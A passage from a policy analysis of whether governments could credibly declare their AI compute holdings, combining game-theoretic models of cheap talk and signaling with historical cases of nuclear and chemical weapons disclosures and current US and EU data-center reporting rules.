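The 1976 revision also supports listing chips by model. The CIA's counts of Soviet weapons proved much more accurate than the prices it assigned to them. Reporting compute only as spending would recreate most of the problems with the Soviet and Chinese budgets.

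Akhromeev's worry applies to any state whose true total is lower than its rivals believe. If American analysts had long assumed that China held 700,000 H100-equivalents, an honest declaration of 400,000 might look like a crude lie and make them more suspicious. Outsiders have already overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. A government in that position would also need to publish supporting records, such as chip purchases, site capacities and electricity use. Like Soviet officials, it might refuse because each disclosure would invite demands for another.

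The rival should also explain how it reached its estimate. The CIA corrected its 1976 and 1983 errors only after years of further research, and a credible Soviet breakdown might have exposed them sooner. If the American analysts explained that their estimate of 700,000 assumed a certain number of chips per megawatt, Chinese officials could say which part of the assumption was wrong. This would reveal something about the analysts' sources, so they would probably share the method for only a few large sites.

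## Theory: when states misreport and when unverified statements are believed

Soviet leaders had reasons to publish a false military budget, and foreign governments had reasons to ignore it. Economists and political scientists have modeled this situation. Their models greatly simplify governments, but each gives conditions under which a statement that nobody can check should change a reader's beliefs.

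### Why rivals can't simply ask

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with two states that dispute $100, where a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer to split the money evenly. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both states that much.

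If two states each expect to win a war, they can't both be right, so they could avoid fighting by comparing what they know about their forces. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it to protect a planned first strike or avoid looking like the aggressor.

In his model, a threatened state can first announce what it would fight over. The aggressor then decides how much to take, and the threatened state fights or gives in. If the aggressor took less after a tough announcement, even a weak state would make one. The aggressor therefore learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever the state says. This result assumes that making the announcement does not in itself leave the state worse off and, for technical reasons, that the aggressor doesn't choose its demand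 at random.

Fearon allows for exceptions when states meet often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation. A yearly compute declaration might qualify, though a state can easily keep a reputation for honesty if its lies take a decade to come out. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, is also more optimistic about talk. In his model, a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but it also has other options, such as building arms or finding new allies. Hostile statements are risky when they can provoke a build-up, so an adversary's costless statements can change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions.

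### What a costless statement can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. How much it can convey depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests differ. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it if both want the same outcome, but talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

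*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models two parties whose interests only partly align. One knows a number and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. Under the paper's assumptions, the sender can credibly report only which range the number falls in.

Suppose a state holds between zero and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, with every total equally likely. Its rival wants the most accurate estimate possible, but the state would like that estimate to be 100,000 too high. If the rival believed exact figures, a state with 200,000 would declare 300,000. The most informative message the state can credibly send is whether its total is below or above 300,000.

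The line falls at 300,000 chips because a state with exactly that many has no preference between the two messages. It would like its rival to believe it has 400,000. If it says "below", the rival estimates 150,000, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the rival estimates 650,000. Both estimates are 250,000 away from the 400,000 it wants. States with fewer chips prefer to say "below" and states with more prefer to say "above", so both messages are true.

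A state that wanted to seem 20,000 chips larger than it is could credibly use five ranges, from 40,000 to 360,000 chips wide. If it wanted to seem at least 250,000 chips larger, no message about its size would be informative. Two governments that distrust each other's exact figures might therefore start with broad bands. The bands should be wider toward the end of the scale where states would like to appear.

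### How much a low declaration should reassure

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a large hidden AI program. The rival declares a low total. States without such a program always declare a low total, but states with one may do so too. The government's new estimate depends on how many of them lie:

chance of a hidden program = (0.3 × share that lie) ÷ (0.3 × share that lie + 0.7)

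| Share of states with hidden programs that lie | Chance of a hidden program after a low declaration |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| Half | 18% |
| One fifth | 8% |

The declaration is worthless if every such state lies, but it is still useful if half of them do, because the estimate then falls by two fifths.

Whether a state lies depends on what it expects to gain, the penalty if it is caught, and the chance of detection. Suppose a successful lie is worth 10 to the state and getting caught carries a penalty of 30. With a detection chance of *p*, the lie is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 25%. If the penalty were only 5, lying would be worthwhile on average whenever *p* was below about 67%. The penalty for a false voluntary declaration might well be small, since the state has broken no treaty.

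These two calculations can be combined. Suppose the gain from lying is spread evenly from 0 to 20 among states with hidden programs, and the penalty is 30 for all of them. At a 25% chance of detection, half of them lie. At 35%, only about a fifth do, and at 40% none do. After a low declaration, the government's estimate of the chance that a state has a hidden program would be 30% with no detection, 18% at a 25% chance of detection, 8% at 35% and zero at 40%, even before it had checked that particular state.

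So imperfect checks can make declarations much more believable, provided that the declaring state also believes they could catch a lie. A satellite program that the state doesn't know about may catch a lie, but it won't discourage one. The numbers here are invented, and how well outsiders could detect hidden compute is a separate question.

### When talk can prevent an arms race

Fearon's model concerns a dispute in which one side wants to take something from the other. Two governments might instead both prefer to avoid an AI race but each fear that the other will start one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that cheap talk can have a large effect in that situation.

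In their model, two leaders decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows their own cost of building but not the other's. Nearly all leaders prefer that neither side builds, but each would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A few have such low costs that they always build.

Fear of those few can lead everyone to build. Suppose the cost of building varies evenly across leaders from 0 to 10, being left behind means a loss of 20, and getting ahead brings a gain of only 0.01. One leader in 1,000 would then build whatever the other did. Leaders with slightly higher costs would build because they might face such a leader, which raises the share who build to 0.3%. That makes building worthwhile for others, and the share grows to 0.7%, then 1.5%, then 3.1%. After nine rounds of this reasoning, everyone builds.

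Now let each leader first send a friendly message ("dove") or an aggressive one ("hawk"). Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no leader gains by abandoning, in which leaders behave like this:

| Leader | Cost of building | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Always builds, apart from rare exceptions that never arise in equilibrium |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Hawk | Builds unless the other also says "hawk" |
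| Normal | Higher | Dove | Builds only if the other says "hawk" |

With the numbers above, about 94% of leaders are normal, and the chance that neither side builds rises from zero to 88%. Fairly tough leaders reveal themselves because they care most about matching what the other side does. Once they have done so, normal leaders can accept the small risk that a friendly message comes from a very tough leader.

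The most dangerous leaders and the most peaceful ones send the same message. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with naval talks before the two world wars. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a pause in warship building for 1913, which Germany rejected. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of Britain's but did not intend to keep to it. A friendly compute declaration could also come from either kind of government, so a reader would be right to trust it only if the most dangerous kind is rare.

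Their result also requires the advantage of getting ahead to be small. If most leaders would build even when they were sure the other side wouldn't, talk can't help. This may be the biggest obstacle to applying the model to AI, because a government that expects the winner to gain lasting dominance has a strong reason to race whatever its rival declares. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that the period before one state develops superintelligent AI carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because states can't commit to keeping a bargain.

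### When silence is bad news

A state's refusal to declare anything also gives other states information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each modeled sellers who can withhold a fact but can't lie about it. Buyers in these models assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so nearly every seller discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with cheap talk.

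Here is the argument for compute. Suppose a state is equally likely to hold 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 or 500,000 chips, can prove its total at no cost and wants to look small:

1. If every state stays silent, the rival assumes the average, 300,000. States with 100,000 or 200,000 would look smaller by disclosing, so they disclose.
2. Silence now suggests an average of 400,000, so a state with 300,000 discloses too.
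3. Silence now suggests 450,000, so a state with 400,000 discloses.
4. Only states with 500,000 stay silent, and everyone knows what their silence means.

The chain stops early if disclosure itself harms a state. Suppose publishing a total reveals enough about a state's sites to be as bad for it as appearing to have 120,000 more chips. States with 100,000 or 200,000 still disclose. But for a state with 300,000, disclosing would be as bad as appearing to have 420,000, while silence makes it appear to have only 400,000. It stays silent, and its rival can't tell it apart from a state with 500,000.

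The argument fails altogether if nobody can prove a total, because a state with 500,000 chips can then claim to have 100,000. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can rule out hidden ones, so a government that wants to look strong can back up its figure more easily than one that wants to look weak, which mostly has to rely on trust.

Silence may also mean only that the government doesn't know its own total.

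### Deliberate ambiguity

Some governments gain from keeping others unsure. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, report that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt abroad, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

Baliga and Sjöström model a big power that may attack and a small power that may secretly try to develop advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be someone who always attacks, someone who never does, or an opportunist who attacks on learning that the small power is unarmed. The small power can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cases in which the small power would try to arm if it couldn't hide anything.

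In those cases, full disclosure always leads the small power to invest in weapons, because an unarmed state that admits inspectors invites attack. If it can keep inspectors out, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection. When weapons are expensive enough, the small power invests less often, and even the big power can be better off not knowing whether it is armed. The drawback is that opportunists sometimes make mistakes, such as attacking a state that turns out to be armed.

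A small power that does have weapons may also stay silent. The big power can't tell whether the small one is a normal government or one that might share the weapons with terrorists, and revealing them could suggest the second. Grossman and Milgrom's argument can also fail because a fact that inspectors can prove may still lead another state to a damaging conclusion about something inspectors can't prove.

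A country with few AI chips might similarly prefer to leave its rivals guessing whether it has a secret AI laboratory. But the comparison is limited because weapons can hurt an attacker as soon as an attack begins, while a stock of chips may take months to produce anything that would deter an enemy. Ambiguity also seems less useful between the United States and China, because each already knows the other has a large AI industry.

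### Reassurance that costs something

A state can make its statements more believable by taking a step that a hostile state would not want to take. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that this works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

In Kydd's 2005 version, two states interact twice, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one. Each can cooperate or defect. Benign states most want both sides to cooperate, while hostile states most want to exploit a partner that cooperates. Neither state knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

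Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give these payoffs for the larger issue:

| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the first issue matters half as much as the second, and each state gives the other only a 20% chance of being benign. If states expect benign ones to cooperate at first and hostile ones to defect, their average payoffs over both rounds are:

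| | Cooperates first | Defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hostile state | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each state does best by acting as the other expects, so cooperation in the first round proves that a state is benign. At 20% trust, this holds only if the first issue matters 40–67% as much as the second. If it mattered less, hostile states would cooperate to set a trap, and if it mattered more, benign states would be too afraid to cooperate. At 10% trust, the range narrows to 20–25%.

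Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory to test this. As the model predicts, players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often and were hindered more by low initial trust than it predicts. Governments may not behave like participants in an experiment, but the narrow range of suitable first steps at low trust suggests that they would also find it hard to choose the right one.

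As a first step, a state might let a rival's officials visit a government site with 30,000 chips before the two sides exchange full compute totals. A visit to a data center that only runs a shopping website would prove little, because a hostile state would lose nothing by offering it. Access to the main national project would reveal more, but even a benign government might refuse it.

### Transparency against security

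*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why a state with no violations to hide may still refuse transparency. An arms control deal has to be transparent enough for the other side to detect cheating, but not so transparent that the other side can use what it learns to gain a military advantage. States cannot reach a deal if no level of transparency meets both requirements.

In the lying example, the chance of detection had to reach 25%. Suppose a state could reach 25% only by allowing visits that would also show a rival how to sabotage its data centers, and that it considers anything above a 15% chance too dangerous. It would refuse the visits, and the rival would remain suspicious even if the state was honest.

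Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count reliably, but not armies or air forces.

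In their model, they treat voluntary reporting as one form of openness, and they note that a rival may infer things from reports that the state didn't mean to disclose. A list of data centers, for example, also gives a rival a list of targets. This conflict between openness and security is worse for things that are small, have civilian uses or are kept near other secrets, and AI chips are small and have civilian uses. The conflict should be milder where private companies own the sites and a free press already reports on them, so the United States would probably give away less by listing its commercial data centers than China would by listing military ones.

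The model assumes that monitoring may miss cheating but never leads to a false accusation against an honest state. This assumption fits chips poorly. Japan's omission of 640 kilograms of plutonium shows that an honest state's records can contain errors that look like cheating, and chip records would probably contain more of them. A state that expects false accusations has another reason not to declare.

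### Who wants the number to look small, and who wants it to look large

These models and governments' other interests suggest several motives for misreporting compute. The same government may want to look small to one audience and large to another:

| Audience | Benefit of a smaller figure | Benefit of a larger figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rival governments | Not alarming them into building faster | Deterring them and bargaining from strength |
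| Foreign export control officials | Hiding smuggled chips | Showing that the controls have failed |
| Negotiators of future limits | Keeping chips outside the limits | A higher allowance, if limits are based on current holdings |
| Investors and engineers | Little | Attracting money and staff |
| Voters | Making the case for more spending | National prestige |

A state that holds smuggled chips has an incentive to leave them out of its declaration. Suppose it has 400,000 chips, of which 60,000 arrived illegally. If it declares 340,000, its figure matches other countries' export records and passes the stock test described earlier. Declaring all 400,000 would get it flagged, and investigators would start looking for the extra 60,000. A government that wanted accurate totals could promise not to use them for export enforcement, but the declaring state might not believe the promise.

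*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong. Staying vague about its strength can be the country's best policy, depending on how aggressive the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. A middle-sized AI power might likewise avoid declaring its total compute if one neighbor would exploit a low figure and another would respond to a high one by buying more chips.

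A declaration's audience affects whether it is more likely to overstate or understate. A public declaration also reaches investors and voters, which makes exaggeration more attractive. In a confidential exchange with a rival, a government has less prestige to gain and more reason to hide smuggled chips or avoid causing alarm. Confidential figures might be more detailed than public ones, but they are also more likely to be too low.

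Exaggeration also makes low declarations less reassuring. In the belief example, half of the states with hidden programs lied, and a low declaration reduced the estimated probability of a hidden program from 30% to 18%. If a fifth of the states without hidden programs exaggerated their compute, that group would make fewer low declarations, and a low declaration would reduce the estimate only to 21%.

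Even a false total can be useful if the reader knows which way the state wants to mislead. If a government declares 340,000 chips, it probably has at least that many if it wants to look small, and no more than that if it wants to look large. When a state has strong motives both to understate and to overstate, the figure sets neither a minimum nor a maximum, and the reader would learn more from a short list of sites that someone could visit.

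## How rivals received earlier disclosures of weapons stocks

A few governments have disclosed the size of their weapons stocks in figures that their rivals could not fully check. The rivals' reactions give some evidence about when a state believes such figures and whether it publishes its own in return.

### The American nuclear stockpile

On 3 May 2010, less than a month after signing the New START treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States announced that it had held 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010) gives the peak as 31,255, in 1967, and presents openness as helping non-proliferation and further cuts. The Pentagon had blocked an earlier declassification proposal from the Energy Department, according to Secrecy News (2010).

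When the United States disclosed the size of its nuclear stockpile, the number surprised few specialists. The Federation of American Scientists, a private group that estimates nuclear arsenals, had come within 87 warheads of it the year before, an error of 1.7% (Kristensen, *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*). What Russian and Chinese analysts believed is not public, but they could read the same estimates and had spies and satellites as well, so they may have learned almost nothing from the announcement.

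Kristensen expected the American disclosure to put significant pressure on other nuclear states. Britain, an ally, announced a ceiling of 225 warheads later that month, but Russia and China did not publish totals. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal later argued that American openness was unlikely to make either country accept limits. Events support that argument insofar as neither country reciprocated. The United States also wanted to show countries without nuclear weapons that it was keeping its disarmament commitments.

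Publication has since depended on who was in office. The Trump administration refused to release the stockpile number for three years. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reports that President Biden's officials resumed publication in October 2021 with a figure of 3,750 warheads for September 2020, 50 below the private estimate. They then refused requests for newer figures in 2023 and early 2024, but released them that July. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts the stockpile at 3,748 in September 2023, two fewer than three years earlier, so a rival that had taken the refusals in 2023 and 2024 as a sign of a build-up would have been wrong.

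### Britain's withdrawn figures

Britain went the other way in March 2021. It raised the ceiling on its stockpile and stopped publishing most of the detail beneath it. RUSI's *Going Ballistic*, from a London defence institute, gives the earlier limits:

| | Before March 2021 | After |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | At most 225, falling to 180 by the mid-2020s | At most 260 |
| Operational warheads | At most 120 | Secret |
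| Warheads deployed on a submarine | At most 40 | Secret |
| Missiles deployed on a submarine | At most 8 | Secret |

Britain's secrecy increased the number of warheads a cautious rival had to plan for by more than the higher ceiling did. A Russian officer who trusted the old figures could assume that Britain had no more than 120 warheads ready for use. Afterwards, the only limit was the official ceiling of 260, so the worst case for operational warheads more than doubled, although the ceiling itself had risen by 16%.

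The UK government wanted that uncertainty, and its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021) argues that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a first strike less tempting. Ministers blamed Russia. The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russian work on missile defence and new weapons in a BBC interview reported by the Arms Control Association. BASIC, a nuclear disarmament think tank, objected that the change challenged Britain's long commitment to transparency. Pugwash's *Note on Nuclear Weapon Announcements in the United Kingdom's Integrated Review* (2021) treats the change as a symptom of worsening relations with Russia.

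If that reading is right, a state is most likely to stop publishing a voluntary figure when its rival most needs reassurance. An agreement to exchange compute figures could require a state to give a year's notice before it stops reporting, although nothing would force the state to comply.

Britain's published numbers were also ceilings. A British official stressed in a Foreign Office blog post (FCDO 2021) that 260 warheads was neither a target nor the actual stockpile. A state could likewise declare its compute as "no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents". That statement would stay true as long as the real total remained below the limit, and it would reveal less than an exact count.

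### Soviet chemical weapons

The Soviet Union did not admit to having chemical weapons until 1987. That October it displayed some to a foreign delegation of 110 at Shikhany, its largest chemical warfare site. Some of the Western officers doubted that they had seen every type, according to NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*.

On 26 December, about two weeks after a summit in Washington, the Soviet foreign ministry said that Soviet stocks did not exceed 50,000 tons of toxic agent, which it said was about equal to the American stock. It also criticized the United States for starting to produce a new kind of chemical weapon ten days earlier. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* reports that the ministry dismissed Western estimates of 250,000 to 700,000 tons as a "deception".

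Western governments would have had to cut their estimates drastically to believe the Soviet figure. The American estimate was about 400,000 tons and the British one about 300,000, according to Leitenberg (2019), in *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program*. Britain was still unconvinced in March 1989, when a defence minister, Archie Hamilton, told Parliament that the claim had come without supporting data and that the real stock was several times higher (Hansard 1989). British visitors to Shikhany had asked to see manufacturing facilities there, but their hosts said these were commercial and kept them out, which gave Britain another reason for suspicion. Hamilton gave Parliament much the same estimate in November 1990 (Hansard 1990).

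The United States and the Soviet Union had meanwhile agreed on a way to follow up the numbers. Under a memorandum signed in Wyoming in September 1989, they would proceed in two phases, which *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes:

1. The two sides exchanged general data and visited sites that the host had chosen. They finished this in February 1991.
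2. They exchanged detailed data in 1994. Each side could then inspect five facilities, which it picked from the other's declared list.

The United States and Russia could also meet to ask each other about anything unclear. But inspectors could not use a list of declared sites to find undeclared ones, and the exchange did not end the dispute. Bowman (2003) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, that American intelligence officials still considered the Russian declarations incomplete, above all on new agents and on binary weapons, which mix two less harmful chemicals to make a poison. The Bush administration declined to certify Russia for further disarmament aid, partly because of concerns about its compliance.

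Russia later declared 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them, and announced in September 2017 that it had finished destroying them. The OPCW, the treaty's own organisation, verified the destruction, according to its *Russian Federation*. Measured against the declared total, the Soviet ceiling from 1987 was accurate and the two Western estimates were about 7 to 10 times too high.

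The Soviets may have disposed of weapons before the count, which complicates this verdict. Leitenberg relays reports that Mikhail Gorbachev ordered officials in 1987 to bury some of the weapons and dump others at sea, so that the total would look comparable to the American one. By one Russian claim, the original stock was ten times the declared tonnage. If so, the Western estimates were close to the truth until shortly before the declaration. The estimates may also have been poor from the start. CIA analysts (1970) wrote that the evidence would not support a confident estimate, and they put the most that nine suspected storage sites could hold at 37,000–48,000 tons. Nobody has established how much of the later gap between the estimates and the declaration came from dumping and how much from bad estimates.

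Russia also left out its Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Gorbachev awarded the program's leaders a Lenin Prize in 1991, just after the first phase of follow-up ended. The declared tonnage could therefore be correct even though the declaration omitted the work that would have worried a rival most. Similarly, a state with 400,000 chips could count them all correctly but leave out the laboratory where its most capable model runs.

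The United States published the size of its chemical weapons stockpile in January 1996, partly to prod Moscow, according to Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Reveals Size of Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (1996). The total was just over 30,000 tons, about what observers had assumed. It excluded another 13,600 tons that the Army counted separately, including material used for testing (Los Angeles Times' *Army Reveals Its Arsenal of Chemicals*). Adding them would have raised the total by about 45%.

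### Iraq's denial in 2002

Iraq's declaration of December 2002 was compulsory, unlike the others. The UN Security Council had demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons programs, and Iraq delivered 11,807 pages. In them, Iraq said it had no weapons of mass destruction when inspectors left in 1998 and had made none since.

Iraq had a poor record of disclosure. For four years in the 1990s, it had denied having a biological weapons program. It had also claimed that it destroyed 15 special missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction there. UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission of the 1990s, reported this example but also acknowledged that other Iraqi accounts had proved correct.

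Hans Blix, the new chief inspector, told the Security Council in a cautious first assessment on 19 December that his inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's denial. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) explains that most questions remained open because Iraq had given no supporting evidence. For instance, Iraq said it had lost 550 mustard gas shells after the Gulf War but could not prove it. Other information seemed to contradict Iraq's statements in only a few cases, such as its account of destroying anthrax.

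The Joint Intelligence Committee's *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) compared Iraq's declaration with Britain's own intelligence and with a dossier the government had published that September. The committee concluded that nothing new in the declaration changed its view. It listed mobile facilities for making biological agents among the omissions. Investigators found no such facilities after the war, so even an honest declaration would have been faulted for leaving them out.

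The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. A few old munitions turned up, but there was no credible sign of new production, so Iraq's denial that it held stocks was largely true. However, Iraq had itself reported 13 missile test flights beyond the permitted 150 kilometres, and in *Regime Strategic Intent* the Survey Group reported plans or designs for missiles with ranges of 400–1,000 kilometres. Analysts who rightly suspected the missile program therefore had some reason to distrust Iraq's other claims.

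In 2006, the CIA reviewed its misjudgment of Iraq. According to passages quoted in Time, Iraq panicked when inspections proved more intrusive than it had expected, and secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, along with the evidence. Its later moves toward openness were genuine but clumsy, and analysts took them as proof that it could still hide things. According to the review, most of what Iraq said had been accurate by the end of 1995, but analysts spent too little time considering whether its behavior had changed. Saddam Hussein's deliberate ambiguity made this harder. After his capture, he told the FBI that the ambiguity had been aimed mainly at Iran (National Security Archive (2013)).

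PBS (2002) reported that the United States called alleged inaccuracies in Iraq's declaration a "material breach" of the UN resolution. The United States invaded in March 2003. A better declaration might not have prevented the war, because the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service had reported in July 2002 that Washington already saw military action as inevitable. If he was right, the quality of the evidence may have mattered more to the inspectors than to the US government.

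### Why rivals believed some numbers and not others

The three disclosures differed in several ways at once:

| | United States, 2010 | Soviet Union, 1987 | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trust | Moderate | Low but rising | Very low |
| Outside evidence | Private estimate within 2% | Western estimates several times higher | Missing records, and intelligence that was wrong |
| Cost to the discloser | Some secrecy | Admitting to a large stock | Weakening a bluff toward Iran |
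| Follow-up | Irregular updates | Visits, data exchange, inspections and destruction | Inspections, which the war cut short |
| Reception | No known dispute | Years of disbelief | Disbelief, then war |

Whether rivals believed a disclosure seems to have depended mostly on whether it agreed with outside estimates, which limits what a disclosure can achieve. The American figure corrected a private estimate by less than 2%. The Soviet figure would have cut Britain's estimate by more than 80%, and Britain rejected it. A government that expects 410,000 chips will readily accept a declaration of 400,000 but learn little from it.

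Rivals had less reason to trust these declarations because a dishonest state could have made them just as easily. A Soviet Union with 300,000 tons could still have claimed 50,000, and an armed Iraq would have filed the same denial. A dishonest state would have found it hardest to destroy its stockpile in front of international inspectors, and Russia did not begin doing that until about 15 years after the Soviet statement.

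Three disclosures and one withdrawal support only tentative conclusions, particularly as these cases are well known because something notable happened. Hindsight also makes the disbelief look more foolish than it was. A government that had trusted Iraq's statements about biological weapons in 1992 would have been wrong for years. It is also unclear whether openness produced trust, since improving relations may have produced both the openness and whatever trust it met. The Soviet figure followed a successful summit and came from a leadership that would publish a much larger military budget in 1989, and the American figure followed a new treaty. The United States released new totals in 2021 and 2024, and Britain a new ceiling in 2021, while relations with Russia were getting worse. But these updated figures that were already public, so they are a weak test of whether a rival would believe a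 first disclosure when relations are worsening.

Iraq's experience offers a warning about records. Suppose the invented state discovers 6,000 smuggled chips that it left out of its last declaration, and quietly shreds them to avoid embarrassment. Two years later, a supplier's records show that the chips arrived, and the rival asks where they are. Even if the state tells the truth, it can't prove it, like Iraq with its mustard gas shells. It would do better to correct the declaration as soon as it finds the chips, record their serial numbers and invite the rival to watch them being destroyed.

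## Whether governments can count their own compute

A state has to count its AI chips before it can declare them honestly. The invented state has records of the 30,000 H100-equivalents it bought. For the other 370,000, it depends on what private owners have to report, and owners in the United States and Europe report electricity use more often than chip counts.

### The American reporting rule that never took effect

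President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came close to creating a register of large American clusters. It required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with very large clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, much as the invented state does for its biggest sites.

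BIS, the export control office, proposed a permanent version in September 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* puts the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, with machines linked at 300 gigabits per second or faster. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* says the duty covered American people and organisations that develop, acquire or possess such models and clusters. They would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so officials would have seen the plans for most quarters twice and could have asked about any change. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions, including questions about the safety and reliability of their models.

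Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have produced a national total. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit speed, or about 51,000 at 8-bit speed. The invented state's national project, with 100,000 H100s, would fall just below the threshold at 16-bit speed but reach nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit speed. If a company had 20 separate clusters of 40,000 H100s, each cluster would fall below the threshold at either speed, even though the company owned 800,000 chips.

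The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on its draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the draft rested not only on that order but also on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. An administration might therefore be able to revive the rule without a new law.

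### What American agencies can learn in 2026

BIS learns about some of the chips that go abroad from export licences, which would help the government declare how many chips American companies own in other countries. Chips that go into data centers in the United States don't need export licences, so BIS can't count them this way. The government's voluntary framework for testing models doesn't fill this gap, because the tests measure what a model can do, not how many chips its developer has.

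Energy statistics cover far more sites. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) started three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers there and planned to ask each about at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the surveys cover electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, cooling and "server metrics". It also promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

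EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. That is enough for fewer than 1,500 H100-equivalents at the 0.7 kilowatts each assumed earlier, so the survey would reach far smaller sites than the 2024 rule would have. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027. It doesn't say in its notice whether answering will be compulsory. Comments are open until 26 January.

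The survey would still be a poor count of AI chips. A 100-megawatt site could hold around 140,000 H100-equivalents, or none if it runs ordinary business software. EIA would also publish only aggregate results, under a law that protects answers given for statistical purposes. Officials drafting a declaration could use the national total, but they couldn't give Beijing the addresses of the three largest sites from EIA's files.

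Electricity grids are a better source for a list of sites. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed a registry of large power users in July 2026. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more, or roughly 70,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these customers may be factories, however. PJM could also cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*), which gives owners a reason to stay off the list.

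A separate set of rules would apply specifically to computing. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) describes November proposals from PJM and from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Congress also passed a bill on 1 December that would make EIA include computing sites in an existing electricity statistics form, according to 商傳媒. None of these measures, as reported, includes a count of AI chips.

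### Europe's first count

Since 2024, the EU has required owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database, either directly or through their national government. They report the site's name, owner, operator and location, along with its power capacity, energy and water use, data traffic, and server and storage capacity. Server capacity is the closest thing to a compute figure, but they don't have to list AI chips by model.

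In the first round, 770 data centers reported out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Rates varied widely:

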